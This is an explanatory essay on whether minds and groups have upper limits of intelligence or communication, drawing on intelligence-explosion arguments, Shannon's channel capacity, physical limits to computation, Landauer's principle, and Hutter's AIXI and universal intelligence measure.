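# Is There a Maximum Level of Intelligence or Communication for Minds and Groups?

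## What it would mean for capability to have an upper limit

An upper limit on intelligence or communication is a level of ability that no mind, machine or group of a given kind can exceed. Finding out whether such limits exist, and what would set them, takes mathematics, physics and the study of people. Capability here means how well a mind or group does on a stated range of tasks with stated resources, such as time, energy and memory. The range of tasks matters because a pocket calculator, for example, is better than any human at long division but worse than a toddler at nearly everything else. The question of an upper limit has no clear meaning unless both the tasks and the resources are specified.

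Much of the recent interest comes from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in numbered premises and looked for ways it might fail. One is the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit and that humans are already near it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, took up that possibility and argued that, on one formal definition of intelligence, a most intelligent agent exists.

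### A maximum, an unreached limit, or no limit

A maximum is an upper limit that some member of a collection reaches. For example, the maximum of the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, is 1. In the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, 1 is an unreached limit. The members get as close to 1 as anyone likes, but none equals 1, and each is followed by a larger one. The whole numbers have no upper limit.

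Some abilities have a maximum that can be reached, some have a limit that can only be approached, and some have no limit. A tic-tac-toe player who never loses against any opponent cannot improve, and many children get that far. Someone who estimates the share of black balls in an urn, by drawing one ball at a time and putting it back, tends to get closer with more draws, but no number of draws guarantees the exact answer. If half the balls are black, the typical error is 5 percentage points after 100 draws and half a point after 10,000. Reciting the digits of pi has no limit, as long as time and memory can grow too.

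A proof that capability has an upper limit does not show that a best possible mind exists, because there may be an endless series of better and better minds below that limit.

### How the answer depends on the scale

Suppose three forecasters answer yes-or-no questions and get 90%, 99% and 99.9% of them right. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The same forecasters' odds of being right are 9 to 1, 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, and odds have no upper limit. Changing the units removes a limit that none of them had reached, without changing anyone's ability or rank. But if some forecaster is right every time, that forecaster has reached a maximum, and no change of units that preserves the ranking can put anyone higher.

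Hutter gives the example of a program whose intelligence I rises towards a maximum of 1. Measured as 1/(1 − I), the same rise goes to infinity. He doubts that this is a real explosion, because he finds the original scale more plausible, and on that scale a gain of 0.001 near the top is tiny. But he adds that in a society of nearly perfect agents, a minute advantage might decide who survives. Chalmers worries that for any measure on which intelligence explodes in Good's argument, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

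That restriction is rather loose, and the purpose of the ability is a better guide to which scale to use. Someone who wins a pound for each correct answer gains almost nothing by going from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Someone who must get 1,000 steps of a proof right in a row succeeds about 37% of the time at the lower accuracy and about 90% of the time at the higher one, if the errors are independent. Accuracy is the natural scale for the first person, while something closer to odds is more natural for the second.

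### Minds that no single ranking can order

A single maximum also requires a single ranking. Suppose that mind A scores 90 on arithmetic and 40 on reading faces, B scores 60 and 75, and C scores 50 and 60. B beats C on both tasks, but A is better than B at arithmetic and worse at reading faces, so the scores alone don't rank A and B. If these are the only possible minds, there is no single best one, and A and B are the two that no other mind beats on both tasks.

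Averaging the scores produces a winner, but which one depends on the weights. With equal weights, B leads by 67.5 to 65, but if arithmetic counts double, A leads by about 73 to 65. Hutter's most intelligent agent is the one with the highest weighted average of this kind across a vast range of environments.

Psychologists have some reason to rank people on one scale, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Many researchers attribute this to a general factor called g. Chalmers notes that others deny that any single property deserves to be called intelligence, and that correlations found among humans need not hold in other kinds of system. He avoids the problem by restating Good's argument without the word "intelligence". The argument then applies to any capacity, such as programming skill, that helps its owner build systems with more of that capacity. Which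 other abilities would increase with it is a separate question, and Chalmers says it is far from obvious whether happiness or wisdom would.

### How growth can stop below the top

Chalmers lists three overlapping "structural obstacles" to runaway growth. The first, limits in intelligence space, is that humans are already at or near the highest level possible. The second, failure of takeoff, is that higher levels exist but people cannot build anything that reaches them. The third, diminishing returns, is that people do build something better, but each later generation improves by less than the one before.

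He illustrates diminishing returns with successive generations that gain 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. If the halving continues forever, capability approaches a limit about 21% above the starting point but never reaches it. This limit comes from the process of improvement itself and could be far below what is possible. He also worries about local maxima. A designer who only makes small improvements may arrive at a system that every small change makes worse, even though larger changes could lead to much better systems.

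Chalmers sees little reason to think humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, and says it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach it so recently. This is a fair argument about where humans stand, but it doesn't show how high the limit is. Hutter also doubts that people are close to optimal but says he cannot rule it out. Chalmers responds to the objection that progress could get stuck at a local maximum by arguing that the space of possible minds has an enormous number of dimensions, and so many routes to improvement, and that designers can jump to a promising region as well as improve step by step. He may be right, but nobody has mapped the space. He considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. He thinks growth is more likely to end through a failure of motivation than through any structural obstacle, because people or machines may choose not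 to continue or may stop others from doing so.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates the limits of intelligence itself from limits that are reached earlier and depend on the starting system, so two explosions might end at different levels. The paper also considers limits on how fast intelligence can improve, which would make progress slower without lowering the final level.

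### Four things that can set a limit

A contestant in a quiz of twenty questions, worth one point each, can face four kinds of limit. The task sets the first, since nobody can score more than 20. The second is information. Two of the questions ask how a fair coin will land tomorrow, and no one can do better than guess, so even an ideal contestant should expect 19 points. The third is resources. Another question asks for the product of two seven-digit numbers within ten seconds, which most people could work out only with more time and a sheet of paper. The fourth is the contestant's own design. The last question shows a numeral made of red dots among green ones, and this contestant is colour-blind, so more time won't help. That limit doesn't apply to a contestant with normal colour vision.

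The task, the available information, the resources and the design of the mind or group can each limit capability, and often several do at once. Relaxing one limit may not help if another still applies, just as extra time doesn't help with the coin questions. Anyone who claims there is an upper limit therefore has to state which of the four they are holding fixed.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists limits that would apply even to a superintelligence, an AI system far above human ability. They include the laws of physics, the need for experiments that no simulation can replace precisely enough, and limits on what can be computed or known. According to *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), any physical agent has limited memory, computing speed and connection to its surroundings, so it cannot hold a complete copy of the world and must use a simplified model.

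Resources also change what counts as a failure. The economist Herbert Simon used "bounded rationality" for the idea that one should judge a decision relative to the constraints on the person making it. By that standard, a contestant who skips the multiplication to save time for easier questions may be playing perfectly. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies the idea to software agents, which must decide how much time, money and computation to spend on deciding.

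### Speed, quality and what a mind can understand

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book on the subject, explains that adding members or organising them better improves the collective form.

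Hutter tests the distinction by imagining changes of speed. If an agent and its whole environment speed up by the same factor, the agent behaves exactly as before and notices nothing. If only the agent speeds up, it has more time to think about each observation, so its decisions should improve, though perhaps only until it has learned everything useful from what it has seen. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information per decision and may be unable to process it. In a game such as tic-tac-toe, a faster brain would let a perfect player finish sooner but not play better.

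A limit on understanding would be different again. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program a computer can run, one step at a time, and so get any answer the computer can. But someone who follows ten million correct steps may have no idea why the result is true, and there may be some truths for which no human could ever understand why.

### Measuring communication with a coin and a telephone line

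For communication there is an exact theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out almost complete. Its unit is the bit, the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. The result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the result is usually no surprise and on average it tells less. The average is the entropy, which for a coin with probability p of heads is

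H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This gives 1 bit for the fair coin, about 0.469 for the lopsided one, and 0 for a coin with two heads.

Entropy also limits how briefly one can report what happened. To send a long record of the lopsided coin in 0s and 1s, the obvious code uses one digit per toss. A code that handles the tosses in pairs, with 0 for the common pair heads-heads, needs only 0.645 digits per toss on average, and the best code for groups of three needs about 0.533. Shannon proved that longer groups bring the figure as close to the entropy as one likes and that no code goes below it. Codes for this coin never reach that limit, but for some sources the entropy is a maximum of efficiency that a code attains. If a source produces four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 average exactly 1.75 digits per letter, which equals the entropy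 in bits.

Noise imposes a second limit. Shannon considers a line that transmits 1,000 binary digits a second and corrupts 1% of them at random. Only 919 bits of information a second get through, rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and identifying them would take another 81 bits a second. If the noise is so heavy that half the digits arrive wrong, the line carries no information, because the other half are right only by luck and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

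The channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a line can carry information with as few errors as desired. Engineers were surprised that it could be above zero. Repeating every message many times removes errors, but it seems to push the rate towards zero as the required accuracy rises. Shannon proved that better codes can make errors as rare as anyone wants at any fixed rate below capacity, and that no code can do this above capacity.

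For a line with random background noise, spread evenly over the frequencies it uses, and a fixed average signal power, the capacity is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N),

where B is the bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise. An ordinary telephone line for speech carries frequencies from 300 to 3,400 hertz, so B is 3,100. If the signal is 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, C comes to about 30,900 bits a second. Doubling the power adds only about 3,100 more, though further doublings would go on adding the same amount without end. Widening the band at fixed power works differently, since a wider band also lets in more noise. With the figures above, the capacity would then creep up towards about 4.5 million bits a second and never arrive.

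None of this concerns meaning, which Shannon set aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem. He gave the digits of pi as an example of a source with zero entropy. No line is needed to send them, because a second machine at the receiving end could compute the same digits. Similarly, people who already share a lot of background can settle a complicated matter with one word. A limit in bits per second therefore does not directly limit how much two minds can achieve by talking.

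### What programs can work out, and how long they take

A question is computable if some program answers every instance of it correctly, given enough time and memory. Some precise questions are not computable. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. In modern terms, suppose that such a checker existed. A programmer could write a second program that takes any program's text and uses the checker to test whether that program stops when given its own text. If the checker's output is "stops", the second program runs for ever; otherwise it stops. Given its own text, the second program therefore stops exactly when the checker's output is that it doesn't. So the checker is wrong about at least one case, however fast the hardware.

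An intractable problem is computable, but the time or memory it needs grows so fast that large cases cannot be solved in practice. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The rule for solving it fits in a few lines, but n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves whatever the method, so each extra disc roughly doubles the work. At a billion moves a second, 64 discs take about 585 years and 100 discs take about 40 trillion years. For many practical problems, such as finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, every known method that guarantees the best answer can take time that grows similarly, but no one has proved that a fast method is impossible.

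## A one-kilogram computer at the limits of physics

The laws of physics limit what any machine can do with a given amount of matter. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) calculated those limits in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* for an "ultimate laptop", an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre computer. It would run about 10⁴⁰ times faster than an ordinary laptop of the time. Lloyd did not explain how to build it and warned that people may never reach some of its limits.

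### Energy limits speed

To flip a bit from 0 to 1, a machine has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. The physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in the 1990s that this takes a minimum time, which depends on energy. In quantum mechanics a system's state is usually a mixture of several energies. Each energy corresponds to an oscillation, and higher energies oscillate faster. The system reaches a fully distinguishable state when the oscillations have drifted so far out of step that nothing of the starting state is left. The time this takes is at least

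t = πħ/(2E),

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) includes the short proof. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t depends on the averages of cos x and sin x, where x is εt/ħ for each energy ε in the mixture. When the two states are fully distinguishable, both averages are zero. For any non-negative x, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging both sides and setting the averages of cos x and sin x to zero gives 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), which rearranges to the limit above.

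Lloyd counts each such change as one operation, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so its limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. An ordinary laptop performs far fewer because nearly all its energy stays in the mass of its particles, and because it uses billions of electrons to store one bit.

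Dividing the machine into parts that work in parallel doesn't raise the total number of operations it performs per second. If a thousand parts share the energy equally, each runs a thousandth as fast, so together they still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Some systems reach the limit for a single operation, so it is a maximum. Lloyd points out that in some early quantum computers, an atomic nucleus in a magnetic field flips in exactly the minimum time for the energy involved. But *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that only a narrow class of states can do this, and that a quantum bit with any randomness in its state cannot.

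### How firm the speed limit is

Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He combined E = mc² with the uncertainty principle to get about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Lloyd reports that other physicists criticised Bremermann for misinterpreting the relation between energy and time. The relation sets the minimum time that a state with a given spread of energies needs to change into a distinguishable state. People often misread it to mean that measuring an energy precisely must take a long time.

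Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, found a gap in how Lloyd's limit applies the theorem to computers. The theorem gives the minimum time needed to reach a fully distinguishable state, but a calculation can make progress before it gets there. Jordan designed a quantum computer whose internal clock is spread over a huge number of program steps. As the clock advances, the machine runs the whole program while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states, however long the program is. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are linked, so the steps still happen in the right order. The number of operations per second can therefore be arbitrarily large relative to the energy. Sinitsyn (2017), in *Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit*, made a related point with a single quantum bit.

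Jordan doubts that the universe allows unlimited speed. He recovers a limit by assuming a maximum density of bits and a maximum signal speed, since neighbouring bits can't interact until a signal has passed between them. He also leaves open whether his design could work despite noise. Until someone settles these questions, 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is known to be an upper limit only for machines that reach a fully distinguishable state with each operation, as ordinary computers do.

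Gravity may lower this limit. Lloyd's calculation assumes a perfect clock, and Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005), in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argue that none can exist. A more accurate clock needs more mass, and too much mass in a small space becomes a black hole. Imperfect timing causes errors, and the speed of light limits how fast the machine can remove them. For the same laptop, they find a limit of about 10⁴⁷ operations a second if its parts work in parallel, and about 10⁴² if it puts all its energy into one operation at a time. These numbers are provisional because the argument depends on unproven ideas about time in quantum gravity.

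### Entropy limits memory

A system that can be in any of 8 distinguishable states can store 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. In physics, entropy measures how many states a system could be in, so the memory of the ultimate laptop is its largest possible entropy, expressed in bits. To estimate it, Lloyd imagines turning the whole kilogram into radiation inside the litre. The temperature would be about 590 million degrees, and the memory would be 2.13 × 10³¹ bits, compared with about 10¹⁰ bits in a laptop from 2000. The estimate depends little on the exact physics, since having 10,000 times as many kinds of low-mass particle would increase the memory only tenfold.

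Such a machine would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, which would make it hard to control. Lloyd also considers ordinary matter with one bit on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram of it would hold about 10²⁵ bits and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit on the information any region can hold, proportional to its radius multiplied by the energy inside. For a one-litre ball containing one kilogram, the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. This is far above Lloyd's estimate, and matter reaches it only when it has collapsed into a black hole.

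### The delay inside a large mind

When the ultimate laptop uses all its memory, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. Light takes about a third of a billionth of a second to cross the ten centimetres from one side to the other, so a bit on one side can flip nearly 10 billion times before a signal from the other side reaches it. The machine therefore works less like one fast processor than like a vast number of fast processors that rarely communicate.

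Compressing the computer shortens the time signals take to cross it. At the extreme, the kilogram becomes a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. Its total speed stays the same, and each bit takes about as long to flip as light takes to travel round the hole, so the whole machine can work as a single unit. But its memory falls to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 5 million gigabytes, which is less than a modern data centre holds. It would evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after some 10³² operations. Nobody knows whether one could put a problem into a black hole and recover the answer, because that depends on a theory of quantum gravity that doesn't exist yet.

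The same conflict applies to a very large mind. Suppose a mind as wide as the Earth takes a joint step only after each part has heard from the far side. Light needs about 0.04 seconds to cross that distance, so the mind can take at most about 23 joint steps a second, however fast its parts are. A mind as wide as the Earth's orbit could take at most about 87 a day. Its parts could think separately between joint steps, but then it would be closer to Bostrom's collective of smaller intellects than to a single intellect.

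This matters little for work that divides into independent pieces, such as trying every key on a large ring, but it matters a lot for a long argument in which each step depends on the previous one and the relevant facts are stored far apart. There is no fixed size at which a mind stops being a single mind, because the maximum size shrinks the more often its parts have to act together.

### The heat from erasing a bit

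A computer that erases a bit sets it to 0, whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that this has a minimum cost in energy. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics never merge two different pasts into one present, so the difference between the 0 and the 1 has to go somewhere. If no other part of the memory keeps it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat for each erased bit is

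kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At body temperature, about 310 degrees above absolute zero, this is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at Landauer's limit. Estimates of how many operations the brain performs vary widely because people disagree about what counts as one. A rough method is to count signals at the synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and about one signal a second at each, the brain has enough energy for 7 million to 70 million erasures per signal. Even if the true number of operations were a hundred times the higher estimate, the energy would allow tens of thousands of erasures for each. Landauer's limit is therefore very unlikely to be what holds human thought back.

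A computer can also avoid this energy loss by not erasing anything. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, any of three input pairs could have caused it, so information is lost. A Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs, and flips the third bit only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the same answer as an AND gate, but the two inputs are still there, and applying the gate again restores the starting values. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that reversible steps like this can carry out any computation. A machine can run the program, copy the answer onto blank memory, and then run the program backwards to clear its intermediate results without erasing them. In principle, then, the energy a computer needs to run doesn't have to be lost as heat.

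Real machines make errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits. Lloyd calculates that the ultimate laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that rate, it would consume energy and release it as heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's total output. Heat alone is a good reason to expect any real computer to run far below the speed limit.

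### Whether thought could go on for ever

A limit on speed does not necessarily limit the total amount of thought. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think forever on a finite store of energy. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, explained his proposal and argued against it.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material. A copy of a creature at half the temperature would then have the same experiences at half the speed. It would use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy. In an expanding universe that keeps cooling, the energy needed for each thought could keep falling indefinitely.

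Waste heat is the obstacle, because the power a creature needs falls with the square of its temperature, while the most it can radiate falls with the cube. Below some temperature, it can't get rid of its heat fast enough. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the creature thinks in bursts, keeps radiating heat while it sleeps, and spends a shrinking share of its time awake.

Suppose the temperature falls as 1/√t, where t is the age of the universe, and the share of time the creature spends awake falls in proportion to the temperature. Averaged over waking and sleeping, its rate of thought then falls as 1/t and its rate of energy use as 1/t^(3/2). Each time the universe doubles in age, the creature does as much new thinking as in the previous doubling but uses only about 71% as much energy. Its total energy use never exceeds about 3.4 times what it used in the first doubling, while its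 total amount of thought has no upper limit.

Krauss and Starkman base their main objection on evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If a constant energy of empty space causes this, faint radiation will always keep everything above a fixed temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero by their figures. The energy needed for each thought then stops falling, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

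They also argue that the plan fails in any universe that expands for ever. The sleeper needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break when nobody is awake to repair it. Reversible computing doesn't help, in their view, because a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter and so has a finite memory. Once the memory is full, the civilisation must either erase data, which uses energy, or keep rearranging the same data. A memory of n bits has only 2ⁿ arrangements, so a mind that never erased anything would eventually repeat itself.

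Dyson answered the second line of argument. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he showed that his main argument still holds if the computers are analog, working with continuous quantities instead of separate digits. But his plan fails if the acceleration continues, which makes the acceleration the stronger objection, though it depends on how empty space will behave over times that nobody can observe. The energy supply is a distant problem in any case, since Krauss and Starkman estimate that it could support life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

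### The most efficient signal

Energy also limits communication. In *The Physical Limits of Communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004) asked how much information light or radio waves can carry for a given power. A signal carries the most information when it is as unpredictable as its energy allows, which means its entropy is as high as possible. The radiation with the most entropy for its energy is heat radiation, the glow of a warm object.

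The most efficient signal therefore looks exactly like thermal radiation to anyone who doesn't have the code. Any recognisable pattern would make part of the signal predictable, and the sender could have used that part to send more information. An astronomer who recorded a message from a civilisation that wastes no energy might mistake it for light from an ordinary star.

A one-watt transmitter can send at most 1.61 × 10²¹ bits a second to a receiver one metre away, if each has an area of one square metre. To get near this limit, the receiver must record where on its surface each particle of light arrives. If it records only energy, timing and polarisation (the direction in which the light vibrates), the limit drops to 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits a second. Lachmann and colleagues describe their result as a thought experiment and give no method for reaching either limit.

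Sixteen times the power gives only eight times the communication rate, so slower messages carry more bits per joule. The rate has an upper limit for any fixed power and antenna size, but no limit if both can grow. Even so, two minds with enormous memories would find it hard to share everything. At the one-watt limit, copying the full memory of the ultimate laptop would take about 420 years.

### Every operation in the universe

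In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same reasoning to all the matter whose light could have reached us since the Big Bang. He multiplied its energy by the age of the universe, divided by ħ, and found that this matter could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations. It could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity can also store information. By his generous estimate, all the computers ever built had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

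Yet 10¹²⁰ operations are only enough for a blind search through the settings of about 400 on/off switches. Suppose a door opens only when every switch in a row is in the right position. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations, and each extra switch doubles the number, so about 400 switches have 10¹²⁰. A computer that used the whole universe since the Big Bang, and needed only one operation per attempt, could just about try them all. With a million times as many operations, it could handle only 20 more switches. Lov Grover's 1996 search method for quantum computers needs roughly the square root of the number of combinations, but that only raises the limit to about 800 switches.

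Now suppose a small light comes on beside each switch when it is in the right position. Anyone can then open the door in a few minutes, with at most 400 flips. So few flips are enough because the person has information about the problem and a method that uses it, and no increase in speed could replace these.

Many operations also achieve nothing that anyone wants. By Lloyd's way of counting, a kilogram of hot gas performs an immense number of operations as its particles move and collide, but these compute only the gas's own motion. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the useful work a system does towards a goal per unit of information it irreversibly processes. A machine that reaches the same goal with half the processing counts as twice as intelligent. The theory is speculative, and by this definition a simple device that does one job with almost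 no processing might outscore a person. But the definition separates what a mind achieves from how much computing it does. To get a limit on intelligence from a limit on operations, we would also need to know the most each operation can achieve on a given task, and physics alone doesn't provide that number.

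## The ideal agent AIXI, and why every real predictor can be beaten

Even a mind with unlimited time and memory would still have to learn about its world from what it observes. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how such a mind should predict, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the method to decisions. The result is AIXI, the most intelligent agent by Hutter's definition of intelligence. No computer can run AIXI, and every predictor that a computer can run fails completely on some sequence that another program predicts perfectly.

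### Predicting with every possible program

Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use this example to show that intelligence tests reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

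Solomonoff made the principle exact by treating each explanation as a program that prints the data. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. For a record of a trillion fair coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

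Solomonoff's predictor considers every program and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards a program as soon as the output disagrees with the data, and uses the weights of the rest to predict the next digit. Suppose the data so far are 0101 and only three programs matter, which are "print 0 for ever" (4 bits), "repeat 01" (6 bits) and "repeat 01011" (9 bits). The second digit ruled out "print 0 for ever". Of the other two, "repeat 01" prints 0 next and "repeat 01011" prints 1. Their weights are 1/64 and 1/512, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 8/9.

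If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, and the predictor always bets on the digit with more weight behind it, it will make at most 100 mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. To see why, suppose the program has K bits. Each mistake lets the predictor discard at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, because the programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. The program that produces the sequence is never discarded, and its weight is 2^(−K), so m cannot exceed K.

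Program lengths depend on the programming language, but a fixed-length translator can convert one language into another. Changing the language therefore changes the bound on mistakes only by a constant (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*).

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor exactly. It would have to determine which programs will print another digit and which will run for ever without printing one, and Turing proved that no general method can tell them apart.

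### From predicting to acting

An agent also has to decide what to do. In Hutter's setting, the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward from the environment. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, the agent could receive 1 for winning the game and 0 at all other times.

AIXI treats every program as a possible environment that takes actions as input and produces observations and rewards as output. It discards the programs that don't fit its history. It then follows the plan π that maximises

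Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(q, π),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and R(q, π) is the total future reward that the plan would collect if q were the real environment. A plan specifies an action for every series of observations that might occur. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the same rule as one line of alternating maximums and averages, with one pair for each remaining step of the agent's life.

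Legg and Hutter illustrate the value of planning with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a sixteenth of the reward for sliding down, and climbing up gives none. An agent that maximises only its next reward will therefore rest for ever, while one that compares whole plans, as AIXI does, will climb once it knows how the slide works.

Hutter describes AIXI's choices as limit-computable when the agent has a fixed lifetime. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled.

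### One number for intelligence

Legg and Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, so simpler environments count for more.

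Suppose there are only three environments. In A, the agent twice chooses between a red and a blue button, and each press of red gives a reward of 1/2. B looks identical, but blue gives the reward instead. In C, the agent plays chess and gets a reward of 1 for winning. Their complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Real environments would need much longer programs, but only the relative weights affect the ranking.

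| Agent | V in A | V in B | V in C | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays chess perfectly, never presses a button | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Presses at random, loses at chess | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Always presses red, loses at chess | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Presses red, switches to blue if red pays nothing, loses at chess | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.313 |
| Presses red, switches to blue if red pays nothing, wins at chess | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.344 |

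No agent can score more than 0.344 here. The weights add up to 0.406, but the first press has to be a guess, and no guess is right in both A and B. Red, which is right in A, is the better guess because A is simpler. An otherwise identical agent that starts with blue scores only 0.281.

The chess specialist comes last, although C is the hardest of the three. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else.

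Υ ignores the time and energy an agent uses, unlike Fagan's measure of useful work per unit of processing. Legg and Hutter defend this choice by arguing that if a rat learned and solved problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. But because Υ ignores resources, it doesn't identify the best mind anyone could build from a given amount of matter.

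### A limit that no computer can reach

AIXI has the highest Υ across all computable environments. This is close to true by definition, because AIXI maximises expected reward using the same weights that are used to sum the scores in Υ. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking designed to match AIXI's equations. The maximum is below 1 because in some environments no action earns any reward.

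AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player always answers "Yes", but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might survive. Υ therefore gives higher scores to agents whose choices are likely to succeed given what they know, even if those choices sometimes fail.

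Hutter concludes that intelligence, measured by Υ, has an upper limit. AIXI reaches this limit, so the limit is a maximum among all conceivable agents. But AIXI is not computable, and Hutter assumes that everything in nature is. No agent that could exist in such a universe reaches the limit.

Leike and Hutter proved that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose the rewards after the first 20 steps make up at most 0.1% of the total. An agent that copies AIXI for 20 steps from a stored table and then does anything will score within 0.001 of AIXI. But with ten possible observations at each step, the table needs more than 10¹⁹ entries, and nobody has a general method for filling it in.

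Programmers have built cruder approximations. Hutter reports one that learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

Hutter doubts that humans are close to the limit. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good reason for the progression to stop just above us. He leaves the question open, though, because behaviour that people once dismissed as irrational has often turned out to be sensible given the right goal. If humans were near the limit, they could understand a society of much faster minds by recording it and playing it back in slow motion. Legg and Hutter add that much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so people might score worse than some learning programs across all computable environments.

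Nobody can settle this by measuring Υ directly, because Υ depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

### A sequence that does the opposite

Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence but is not computable itself. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. By his definition, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

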